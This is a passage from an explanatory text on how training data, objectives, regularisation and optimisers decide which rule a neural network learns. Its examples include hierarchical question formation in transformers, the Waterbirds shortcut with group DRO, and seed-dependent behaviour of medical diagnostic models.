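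The training objective changed the result for recurrent networks too. A GRU learned the hierarchical rule for questions when Ahuja and colleagues trained it as a language model, but not when they computed the loss only on the output. So the recurrent networks' poor scores in 2020 were not due to architecture alone.

Predicting the original sentence affects which auxiliary the network moves, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest this is because the network needs a simple account of the sentences and the rule together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tracking clauses adds 10 units of complexity. Finding the main auxiliary adds 1 more once the clauses are known, and finding the first auxiliary adds 3 in any case. If the network only has to form questions, the total is 11 with the hierarchical rule and 3 with the linear rule. If it has to track clauses anyway to predict the sentences, the totals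 are 11 and 13, so the hierarchical rule gives the simpler account, even though both rules still fit the training questions equally well.

### Both rules inside one network

The preference can win without eliminating its rival. Ahuja and colleagues took a network after 15,000 training steps, when it gave the hierarchical answer 30% of the time, and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from other words. They left the weights unchanged. One selection of heads gave the hierarchical answer every time. Another never did, but still answered every ordinary test question correctly. (To choose the heads, they used 100 sentences of the withheld kind, so the search had information that training lacked.)

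Both selections of heads could still be found for the rest of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, the network generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps. They then tried 128 search settings and found no selection of heads that followed the linear rule. Where such examples can be collected, adding them is therefore more reliable than waiting for the network's bias to take effect.

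### Is the hierarchical grammar simpler?

Ahuja and colleagues also tested whether an ideal learner with a preference for simple grammars would choose the hierarchical rule. They used a task with only present-tense sentences, in which the network has to choose the verb that follows, say, "my zebra by the yaks". For an ideal learner, the probability of a grammar G given data D is

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) · P(G).

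The first factor measures how well the grammar fits the data. The second is the prior, which is higher for simpler grammars, meaning those with fewer phrase categories and fewer rules for building phrases.

They compared four grammars. The hierarchical grammar makes each verb agree with its subject, and the linear one makes it agree with the nearest noun. The list grammar lists every sentence type, where a type is a sequence such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The loose grammar lets any kind of word follow any other. The table gives natural logarithms, so the prior and the fit add up to the total, and the grammar with the highest total is preferred.

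| Grammar | 120 types: prior | Fit | Total | 12 types: prior | Fit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Loose | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

The list grammar always fits best. It gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, for a fit of −120 × ln 120, or about −574. But it needs a separate rule for every type, so the prior penalises it heavily. On the larger dataset, the hierarchical grammar has the highest total because it can reuse phrases, and so needs 38 rules where the linear grammar needs 63. On the smaller dataset, the loose grammar has the highest total because there is too little variety for a more detailed grammar's better fit to outweigh its larger penalty.

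Transformers trained on sentences of the 120 types almost always made the main verb agree with its subject. Those trained on the 12 types did so about half the time, showing no preference for either rule. Ahuja and colleagues report that the networks' choices correlate with those of an ideal learner, but they do not present this as evidence that the networks contain such grammars.

The correlation rests on two datasets, and the smaller one fits it less well. The hierarchical grammar beats the linear grammar there too, by 17 units, which makes it about 24 million times as probable, so ranking only these two would have predicted the wrong result. The account works only because the loose grammar beats both, but a learner that adopted the loose grammar would ignore agreement in its training sentences too. Still, the comparison explains how a rule that seems more complicated can belong to the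 simpler overall description of varied data.

### How the mix of sentences settles the rule

The composition of the data can determine which grammar a network learns, even when every training question is ambiguous. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the training questions fixed and changed only the sentences that the network had to copy. Some of these had a relative clause between the subject and its verb, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a structure called *centre embedding*. In the others, any relative clause came at the end.

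They trained each version with 50 seeds. No run learned the hierarchical rule when the copying examples included no centre-embedded sentences, but most runs did when all the copying examples were centre-embedded. Accuracy on the ordinary test was 100% in both cases.

The copying examples don't show which auxiliary to move, so they are compatible with both question rules. They can still make a network more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, because predicting centre-embedded sentences requires linking verbs to subjects across a clause, and the hierarchical rule can use the same links.

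Mixing the two kinds of sentence made the outcome less predictable. When 10% of the copying examples had no centre embedding, the runs that stabilised scored near either 100% or 0% on the withheld questions, depending on the seed. Other runs kept switching between the rules. Neither the training loss nor ordinary test accuracy showed this instability, so a designer would have needed examples of the withheld kind to notice it. Differences between seeds can be equally hard to see in medical models.

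Qin and colleagues also varied the number of different sentence structures among centre-embedded copying examples:

| Distinct structures | Typical result |
| --- | --- |
| fewer than 5 | stable, but no general rule |
| about 5 to 20 | unstable |
| 50 or more | stable, hierarchical rule |

When the training data contained very few sentence structures, the networks formed questions correctly from sentences with those structures but could not extend the rule to new ones. This is closer to a contrived solution than to the linear shortcut, since the network gives the intended answer only for familiar structures. When the data favoured the linear rule, greater variety again led networks to learn a general rule instead of memorising, but they learned the linear rule rather than the intended one.

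Weight decay had a similar effect in a task with brackets. A string such as "())(" has as many opening as closing brackets but doesn't nest properly, so a network trained only on strings where the two properties coincide could learn to check either one. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that weight decay made networks follow general rules more consistently. It increased the preference for nesting in two-layer networks, but increased the preference for counting in networks with one or three layers. A designer who wanted the nesting rule therefore could not have relied on weight decay to select it.

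Earlier training can also lead a model to prefer hierarchical rules. Ahuja and colleagues describe work by Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen in which transformers favoured such rules after first being trained on natural text, such as Wikipedia or transcripts of speech to children. Training on speech to children took orders of magnitude less text than training on Wikipedia to produce this preference.

### A memory suited to nested clauses

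A designer can also build in something weaker than a parse tree. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added a *stack*, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, to transformers and recurrent networks. This suits nested clauses because a network can store the unfinished main clause when a relative clause begins and retrieve it when the relative clause ends. The network learns what to store and when through gradient descent, without labels marking where clauses begin.

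Their most successful version was a transformer whose stack tracks many possible parses at once, each with its own weight. On the withheld questions, it assigned an average probability of 32% to the entire correct output, whereas networks without parse trees had typically produced none of these questions in full. The recurrent networks with stacks failed even the ordinary test, probably because they could not retain enough of the sentence to copy it.

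Checking the entire output also showed that the usual measure, the question's first word, can mislead. An ordinary transformer in the same experiment tended to choose the correct first word, but its complete questions followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Murty et al. and Ahuja et al. scored questions by their first word, so their figures show which auxiliary a network moved to the front, not whether it formed the whole question correctly.

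The stack helped more on some tasks than on others. On German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, even the ordinary transformer tended to follow the hierarchical rule. On verb tense, the transformer with the many-parse stack did better than the others, but it still made verbs agree with the nearest noun more often than with the subject.

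## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds

Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs made for studying shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background. Networks learn to classify birds by background even though this shortcut gives the wrong answer for the other 5%, whereas the linear rule in the experiments on English questions got every training question right.

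| Group | Training images | Background gives the right answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | yes |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | yes |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | no |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | no |

(The approximate counts follow from the total of 4,795 images, the smallest group and the 95% split.)

The intended solution uses the bird to classify each image. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right but every image in two of the groups wrong. To fit the whole training set, it must also memorise about 240 exceptions, so it combines a shortcut with a contrived solution.

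Average accuracy hardly reveals the problem, because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues also measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. They put half the birds of each type on each background in the validation and test sets, so that the rare groups had enough images to measure accuracy on. To compute average test accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training data.

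### Regularisation with and without a group objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the average loss in the group where that loss is highest:

minimise over w: max over g of L_g(w),

where w stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average loss in group g. The training algorithm keeps an importance score for each group, raises the scores of groups with high losses, and takes larger steps on examples from groups with high scores.

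Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a convolutional network already trained on other images, with each objective. The standard setting used ordinary weight decay and 300 passes through the data. They then tried weight decay 10,000 times as strong and, in separate runs, stopped training after one pass.

| Setting (Waterbirds) | Objective | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
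| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | ordinary | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Standard | group DRO | 97.4% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight decay | ordinary | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Strong weight decay | group DRO | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | ordinary | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Early stopping | group DRO | 93.2% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Strong weight decay made ordinary training much worse on the worst group, but improved group DRO. In the standard setting, the network fits every training image, so the loss is close to zero in every group and the two objectives barely differ. Strong regularisation prevents a perfect fit, and the objective then determines which images the network gets wrong. The average loss rises least if the network misclassifies the few images in which the bird doesn't match the background, but under group DRO, misclassifying a whole group raises the loss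 as much as misclassifying every image.

Invented numbers show how this works. Add a penalty with strength λ to the error rate, as in the objective J, and compare four rules at λ = 0.1:

| Rule | Average error | Worst-group error | Penalty | Total with average error | Total with worst-group error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background only | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| Background, exceptions memorised | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
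| Bird, with some mistakes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bird, mistakes memorised | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The average objective selects the background rule, while the worst-group objective selects the bird rule. At λ = 0.001, the penalty is too weak to prevent memorisation, and both objectives select the background rule with memorised exceptions, for a total of 0.004. The bird rule is selected only when the penalty is strong enough to prevent memorisation and the worst-group objective gives more weight to the background rule's errors.

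On Waterbirds, group DRO helped somewhat even in the standard setting. It did not help in that setting on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the network predicts hair colour and gender is the shortcut. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, blond men. With strong weight decay, accuracy on that group was 37.8% for ordinary training and 86.7% for group DRO. On a language task, group DRO gained from early stopping but not from stronger weight decay, so strong weight decay is not a reliable choice for every network.

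Even with strong weight decay, group DRO left a gap of 15.4 percentage points between training and test accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, compared with 1.0 on the largest, landbirds on land. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the loss of each group of n images. With C = 2, the best value they found, this adds about 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest, so training puts more weight on the group that the model is more likely to overfit. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell to 93.7%.

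All of this requires a group label for every training image, so someone must already suspect that the background is misleading and record it. The finished network doesn't need the labels, and they don't have to be perfect during training. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, not far below the 86.7% with the correct labels.

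### Larger networks and the cost of memorising

A simpler way to use group labels is *reweighting*, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all groups count equally. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger models trained this way did better on average and worse on the worst group. On CelebA, their narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. (Without reweighting, the worst group did badly at every size.)

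They saw the same pattern on Waterbirds, where they varied the number of random features rather than the size of a neural network. They fed the outputs of a fixed, pretrained network through these features and trained only a linear classifier on top. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, while models large enough to fit the training data got no lower than 42.4%. This harm can accompany double descent when the inductive bias favours the wrong solution.

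Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by the number of examples a model has to memorise under each rule. A small model can't memorise the rare groups, and reweighting makes their errors count for more in the training loss, so it can reach a low loss only with a rule that works in all groups. A large model can rely on the background and memorise the exceptions. If the bird is harder to recognise than the background, a rule based on the bird makes mistakes in every group, and the model has to memorise more examples than if it had used the background.

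They proved a version of this for a linear model with many noise inputs, which it can use to memorise individual examples. The squared norm of a solution that uses the shortcut needs to grow only with the number of exceptions, whereas that of a solution that uses only the intended feature must grow with the size of the whole training set. The smallest-norm solution therefore uses the shortcut when exceptions are rare and the intended feature is noisy. In simulations where the groups were made equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones.

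Reweighting examples doesn't change this ranking, but deleting some of them does. Once a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent approaches the same solution whatever positive weights the examples have. Sagawa and colleagues instead discarded images at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all the data. Their average errors were about the same. In the balanced set, gender no longer predicts hair colour, so a network that relied on it would have to memorise half the images.

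### Simple features against complex ones

That explanation depends on the intended feature being noisy, but networks can take a shortcut even when the intended feature predicts every label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. In their example of telling white swans from bears, colour separates most of them with a simple boundary but fails on polar bears. Shape could work almost always but needs a more complicated boundary.

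In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the vehicles at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these networks still reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the vehicles alone, so it could learn the feature it had not used.

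The pattern held with weight decay and dropout, and even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. It also held in another synthetic dataset, where the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%. Shah and colleagues searched over step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay, but the networks still relied entirely on the simple feature and got about 5% of test examples wrong. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones perfectly.

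These datasets were designed to make simplicity easy to define, which is harder to do for real photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations relied on such data because features had no general definition, and they offer a rigorous one for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues present the link to real-world shortcuts as a conjecture.

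### How a large margin can select the shortcut

Simplicity of this kind can't explain a choice between two features that both need only a straight boundary. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. The classifier fitted all the training data but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. Using the reliable input alone would have given 100% on both.

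The explanation is again that gradient descent tends toward a large margin relative to the size of the weights. With two classes, an example's margin is the model's output, negated for one class so that a positive margin means a correct prediction. When a linear classifier can get every training example right, the direction of its weights approaches that of the *max-margin* solution, the smallest-norm weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

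This can favour a shortcut. Suppose the bird's body supplies an input of size 1 that always indicates the right class, and the background supplies an input of size 10 that indicates the wrong class in ten training photographs. Each of those ten also has a unique mark, such as a scratch on the lens, which supplies an input of size 20 in that photograph and zero in all others.

Using the bird alone takes a weight of 1, for a squared norm of 1. Using the background takes a weight of only 0.1, but gives the ten exceptions a margin of −1. Each private mark must then add 2, which takes another weight of 0.1. The squared norm is

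0.1² + 10 × 0.1² = 0.11,

about a ninth of the cost of using the bird. The best mixture is slightly cheaper still, at 0.099, and gets 90% of its output on ordinary photographs from the background. Given a new waterbird on land without a familiar scratch, it has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and so gets the answer wrong. Only when there are more than 99 exceptions does the bird alone become cheaper than the background with its marks.

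Puli and colleagues proved a similar result with random noise instead of private marks. It holds only if there are few exceptions, a large enough shortcut and enough noise inputs, but it can hold when the model has fewer weights than training examples. Overparameterisation can therefore make a model more likely to rely on a shortcut, but it isn't necessary for this to happen.

Their remedy is to make the margins equal. They tried several loss functions that reward a larger margin only up to a point and penalise it beyond that. A model that relies on the background has larger margins on the common groups than on the exceptions, so evening out the margins pushes it towards relying on the bird. When their linear problem has fewer weights than examples, the only solution with exactly equal margins uses the reliable input alone. With more weights, this is no longer guaranteed. In the example of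 the scratches, the background and the private marks together give every photograph a margin of exactly 1, so this remedy would not rule out a solution that relies on them.

Margins also don't explain what Shah and colleagues observed. On their data, a classifier that combined all the features would have had a larger margin than one that used only the simple feature, but the networks they trained ended up with the smaller margin. Preferring simple boundaries and preferring large margins can each lead to a shortcut, and correcting one preference doesn't necessarily correct the other.

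### When simplicity suits the task

The strength of the simplicity bias is partly a design choice. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adjusted it by changing the *activation function*, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers trained networks with one curve, altered the curve to improve accuracy on validation data, and repeated this with new starting weights and new subsets of the data.

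The search gained almost nothing on ordinary image classification, and when it started from ReLU, it ended at an activation function much like a smooth variant already in wide use. New activation functions clearly helped when the same networks had to output the class number as a quantity instead of choosing a class. They also closed the performance gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tables of real-world data, where a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. The networks that improved also learned more complex functions, as measured by how much the output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

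Teney and colleagues also found that changing the curve could change which features a network used in images with shortcuts. However, the search optimises the curve for whatever validation data it receives. They found the usual bias nearly ideal for images as measured by ordinary test accuracy, but a bias can be nearly ideal by that measure and still fail on waterbirds in a forest.

How much data there is also affects which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total cost of a rule is

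(bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits to correct its prediction of each label),

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose, with invented lengths, that a background rule takes 100 bits and a bird rule 1,000. If the background is right 95% of the time, correcting its predictions costs about 0.29 bits per label, while a perfect bird rule needs no corrections. The bird rule becomes cheaper after about 3,100 examples. If the background were right 99% of the time, it would take about 11,100. If it were always right, no amount of data would be enough, because the extra examples would cost both rules nothing.

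More data can also do harm, because the most accurate rule on the training distribution may be a complicated one that exploits details specific to the data's source. Training then selects the intended rule only if the dataset is large enough to rule out the simple shortcut but too small to favour the complicated rule.

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits that a network had to classify as small or large. Colour served as a simple shortcut, and a set of small watermark patterns served as a complex one. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to the digit's shape in one set-up and from shape to the watermarks in the other. Across configurations, the predicted and observed training-set sizes at which they switched had a correlation of 0.976.

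The theory is not fully independent of the networks, because Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's length from how many examples a network needed to learn its feature when no other feature was informative. The experiment therefore shows that learning speeds for separate features can predict which one a network will use when several are informative, but it does not explain why networks learn colour quickly. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses its own separate features, whereas real networks often mix them.

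### Changing the optimiser

The training algorithm also matters. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a faster method that developers have used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. In a simplified linear network, gradient descent learns stronger patterns before weaker ones. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that the update's independent directions all have about the same size, and a simplified version of Muon learns strong and weak patterns together.

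They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, each with one extra pixel lit at a position that identified the digit. They then tested it on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon, because the digit was the stronger pattern and the network learned it before relying on the pixel. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned it early and Muon did better. As with the sensor that reported in millimetres, the size of a feature affected how much the model relied on it.

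So neither optimiser is safer in general, and a designer would need to know how strong the shortcut is to choose between them. Dragutinović and colleagues compared the networks when each was most accurate on images without the pixel, so even the decision about when to stop training used information that the training images lacked. Their experiments were small and do not establish how Muon's bias affects large models.

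### Learning several solutions and choosing later

Another approach is to train several models that rely on different features and choose between them afterwards, instead of looking for a bias that ranks the intended solution first. Training the same network repeatedly is not enough. When Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks, every one of them had relied on the simplest feature, so the combination ignored the complex ones too. The training procedure has to make the models rely on different features. Removing the simple feature did this in their experiments, but only because they knew which feature to remove. *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, a 2022 paper by Damien Teney and others that Marty and colleagues cite, reports that training a deliberately diverse set of models finds solutions that perform better under distribution shift.

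Choosing between a bird model and a background model takes little data once we have both. If the bird model is right on 90% of the photographs where the two disagree, labelling five of those photographs and taking the model that is right more often selects the wrong one less than 1% of the time. Unlabelled photographs can show where the models disagree, but someone still has to say which answer is correct, or know that the background shouldn't matter. The intended solution also has to be among the candidates, and no procedure can try every perfect fit, since even the seven-bit problem had 2⁶⁴ of them.

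Ordinary tuning is already a choice of this kind, because researchers train many versions of a network and keep the one that does best on validation data. Puli and colleagues tuned each method twice, first by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels on the validation images, and then by accuracy averaged over the classes, which doesn't. One method they compared, Just Train Twice, treats the examples an ordinary network gets wrong as likely exceptions to the shortcut and gives them more weight in a second round of training. The last row is for a penalty on the square of the network's output, which Mohammad Pezeshki and others proposed in 2021. Puli and colleagues argue that it works by making the margins more even.

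| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, no group labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on squared output | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |

The output penalty did best in every column, which is evidence that a better-suited bias can help without group labels, though these are averages of only two runs. But on CelebA, every method lost at least 11 points without group labels, and Just Train Twice fell below ordinary training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between avoiding a spurious feature and predicting well on data like the training data, which suggests one reason why average accuracy can be a poor guide.

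On Waterbirds, the group labels made almost no difference to the choice, probably because the standard validation set already places half of each type of bird on each background. A model that relies on the background therefore loses validation accuracy even without group labels.

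## Medical models that agree on the test set and disagree in use

Waterbirds was built around a known shortcut and includes photographs that expose it. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model may have only its average score on held-out patients, which many different models can reach. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much such models differ. They repeatedly ran realistic training procedures, including several built for medical use, changing only the random seed or another arbitrary detail each time.

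They first checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores. Then they gave each model a *stress test*, an evaluation aimed at a requirement that the held-out score doesn't measure. Some stress tests score a model separately on different groups of patients, or on inputs from a new source. Others change one detail of an input that shouldn't affect the output, and check whether the output changes.

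### Eyes and skin

The first medical model detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues took a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further, or *fine-tuned* it, on retinal images from the United States and India. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting weights used for fine-tuning, then tested them on images from a type of camera that took none of the training images.

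Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera's images than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, and AUCs are noisier on small samples, but the difference in variation held in a statistical test that allowed for this (p = 0.007).

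Two of the copies also differed in *calibration*, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the eyes it gives a 30% risk have the disease. The two copies' calibration was nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. At a clinic with that camera, the actual disease rate among eyes given the same risk estimate would therefore depend on the seed.

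The evidence from skin images is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types, using the Fitzpatrick scale. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than it did overall. To see whether small samples could explain this, they shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation again. Only type IV, with 798 images, showed more variation than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). With four types tested, at least one result this extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time if the tests were independent. The researchers call these results exploratory.

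### The hour of a blood test

The third medical model is a recurrent network that predicts acute kidney injury, a common and dangerous complication of hospital stays. Every six hours, it uses the patient's electronic health records to estimate the risk over the next 48 hours. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, which is measured in blood tests. Most patients have a routine test in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests later in the day. Kidney injury appears in 2.2% to 2.4% of records at any hour, but among records with a creatinine test, the rate is 5% to 6% before noon and about 9% after it. The hour of a test is therefore a clue to how worried the staff are. A model that relies on this clue could fail in a hospital with different routines.

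D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three recurrent designs. In one stress test they shifted the recorded times, and in another they did the same and also removed blood tests outside a small standard panel. The table shows the range of scores for the hours from midnight to 6am, on a 100-point measure that rewards catching many cases with few false alarms.

| Records | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
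| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 34.4 | 35.6 | 1.2 |
| Times shifted | 33.5 | 35.2 | 1.6 |
| Times shifted, blood tests removed | 32.3 | 34.3 | 2.0 |

The gap widened but stayed small, and much of it came from the choice of recurrent design. Among the five LSTM networks, which differed only in seed, the gap grew from 0.2 to 0.5.

Decisions about individual patients varied much more. D'Amour and colleagues took two of the LSTM networks and counted how many warnings each one added or withdrew after the changes. These are the counts for creatinine tests from midnight to 6am, moved to the afternoon:

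| | Warnings withdrawn | Warnings added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First network | 1,400 | 394 |
| Second network | 1,206 | 764 |
| Same change in both | 423 | 103 |

The test data contained about 333,000 creatinine tests from those hours, so each network changed well under 1% of its decisions. The two networks differed only in their seed, but they mostly changed different decisions.

Removing the time of day from a network's inputs does not guarantee that the network stops using that information. A network trained without it scored 36.8 on held-out data, slightly above the range of 34.6 to 36.6 for the networks that had it. But D'Amour and colleagues could still recover the time of day from this network's internal state with 85% accuracy, because other parts of the record reveal it.

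### The same pattern in photographs and text

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation outside medicine. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and test accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Larger networks first trained on a much larger set of images did better on average, but their accuracy still varied more on altered images than on ordinary ones.

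For text, they used BERT, a language model that learns from general text before developers fine-tune it for particular tasks. They trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how strongly they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The random seed used in the first stage of training also affected these associations, so a model fine-tuned from a published one keeps some of its arbitrary associations.

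### What variation between seeds can show

Some failures in use, such as those involving ink marks around skin lesions, come from a structural conflict between held-out accuracy and the desired behaviour rather than a tie between equally accurate models. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if such conflicts were the whole explanation, identically trained models should have roughly the same defects. When they have equal held-out scores but different defects, the data must allow more than one solution, and the choice between them was arbitrary.

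A simple epidemic model shows how a tie can exist without any conflict. Each infected person transmits the disease at rate β and remains infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D,

so early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. With β = 1.3 and D = 1, the rate is 0.3 per day, and with β = 0.35 and D = 20 it is also 0.3. The first pair leads to a peak at which about 3% of the population is infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 58%. The true pair fits the early data perfectly, but so do many others. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists resolve the tie with outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

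Variation between seeds is good evidence of a tie, but a lack of variation is not evidence against one. In the two-instrument example, training from zero always gives the same reliance on the sensor, even though infinitely many solutions fit. Changing the seed reveals only the ties that the training procedure breaks at random. D'Amour and colleagues say that their method similarly underestimates the problem, because they varied few of the arbitrary choices that go into a model.

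The variation also doesn't account for most of the failures. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 networks' scores by 56 points on average, far more than the differences between them, so choosing a better seed would recover only a few points. Some of the loss may come from a shortcut that every network learned, and some from detail that pixelation removed.

### The regularisation was already there

These training procedures already included the usual remedies. The image networks were convolutional, and D'Amour and colleagues note that their deep learning procedures used standard techniques such as early stopping. Early stopping uses the held-out score to decide when to end training, so it cannot distinguish between models with the same score.

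D'Amour and colleagues' clearest test with weight decay used a linear model that predicts pressure inside the eye from age, sex, body mass index and 129 genetic variants. People tend to inherit certain variants together, so geneticists group these into clusters and keep one variant from each. The researchers made this selection 1,000 times and trained a model on each set of variants, choosing the strength of weight decay by testing on parts of the training data. The models were trained on 82,309 British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and had similar errors on other British participants. On 14,898 participants with different ancestry, their errors varied widely, and their ranking on one group was only weakly correlated with their ranking on the other (0.135).

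One variant in a cluster may affect eye pressure while another only tends to occur alongside the first. The two are nearly interchangeable as predictors in the British data, but they may occur together less often in another population. A penalty on large weights does not distinguish the causal variant from the other.

Weight decay can also make the solution unique in one architecture but leave many possible solutions in another. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) compared neural networks with logistic regression, a simpler model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, using weight decay in both. With fixed data, logistic regression has a single best solution, which standard software finds every time. A neural network can reach many solutions, depending on its random starting weights and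 the order of its training examples.

Miller and Blume retrained each model 100 times and measured how often pairs of the retrained models disagreed about whether a patient's risk exceeded a treatment threshold. If 90 models put a patient above the threshold and 10 put the patient below it, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, or 18%. On simulated data with 5,000 training examples, all the model designs had average accuracies of 74.0% to 74.1%. But the neural networks' predictions for individuals were much less stable, both on this data and when predicting deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. Changing only the random seed could alter an individual's predicted risk about as much as drawing a whole new training set. The patients came from the same source as the training data, so the models disagreed even without a distribution shift.

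Logistic regression is this stable because it cannot represent most of the functions that a neural network can. Its predictions are repeatable but not necessarily correct, since it can rely on the same shortcut every time.

### Choosing by the requirements of the application

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models against the specific requirements of their use and checking that the results are stable across seeds. One general benchmark is not enough, because a model's score on one stress test was often a poor predictor of its score on another. They also recommend adding requirements to training, through constraints or penalties designed for the application.

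They expect such additions to reduce held-out accuracy little, if at all, when the problem is underspecification, because an acceptable model is already among those with the best scores. In a structural conflict, avoiding the shortcut must lower accuracy on data like the training data. The result from the network trained without the time of day is consistent with this prediction, but it comes from only one preliminary experiment.

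### Clinicians' expectations as constraints

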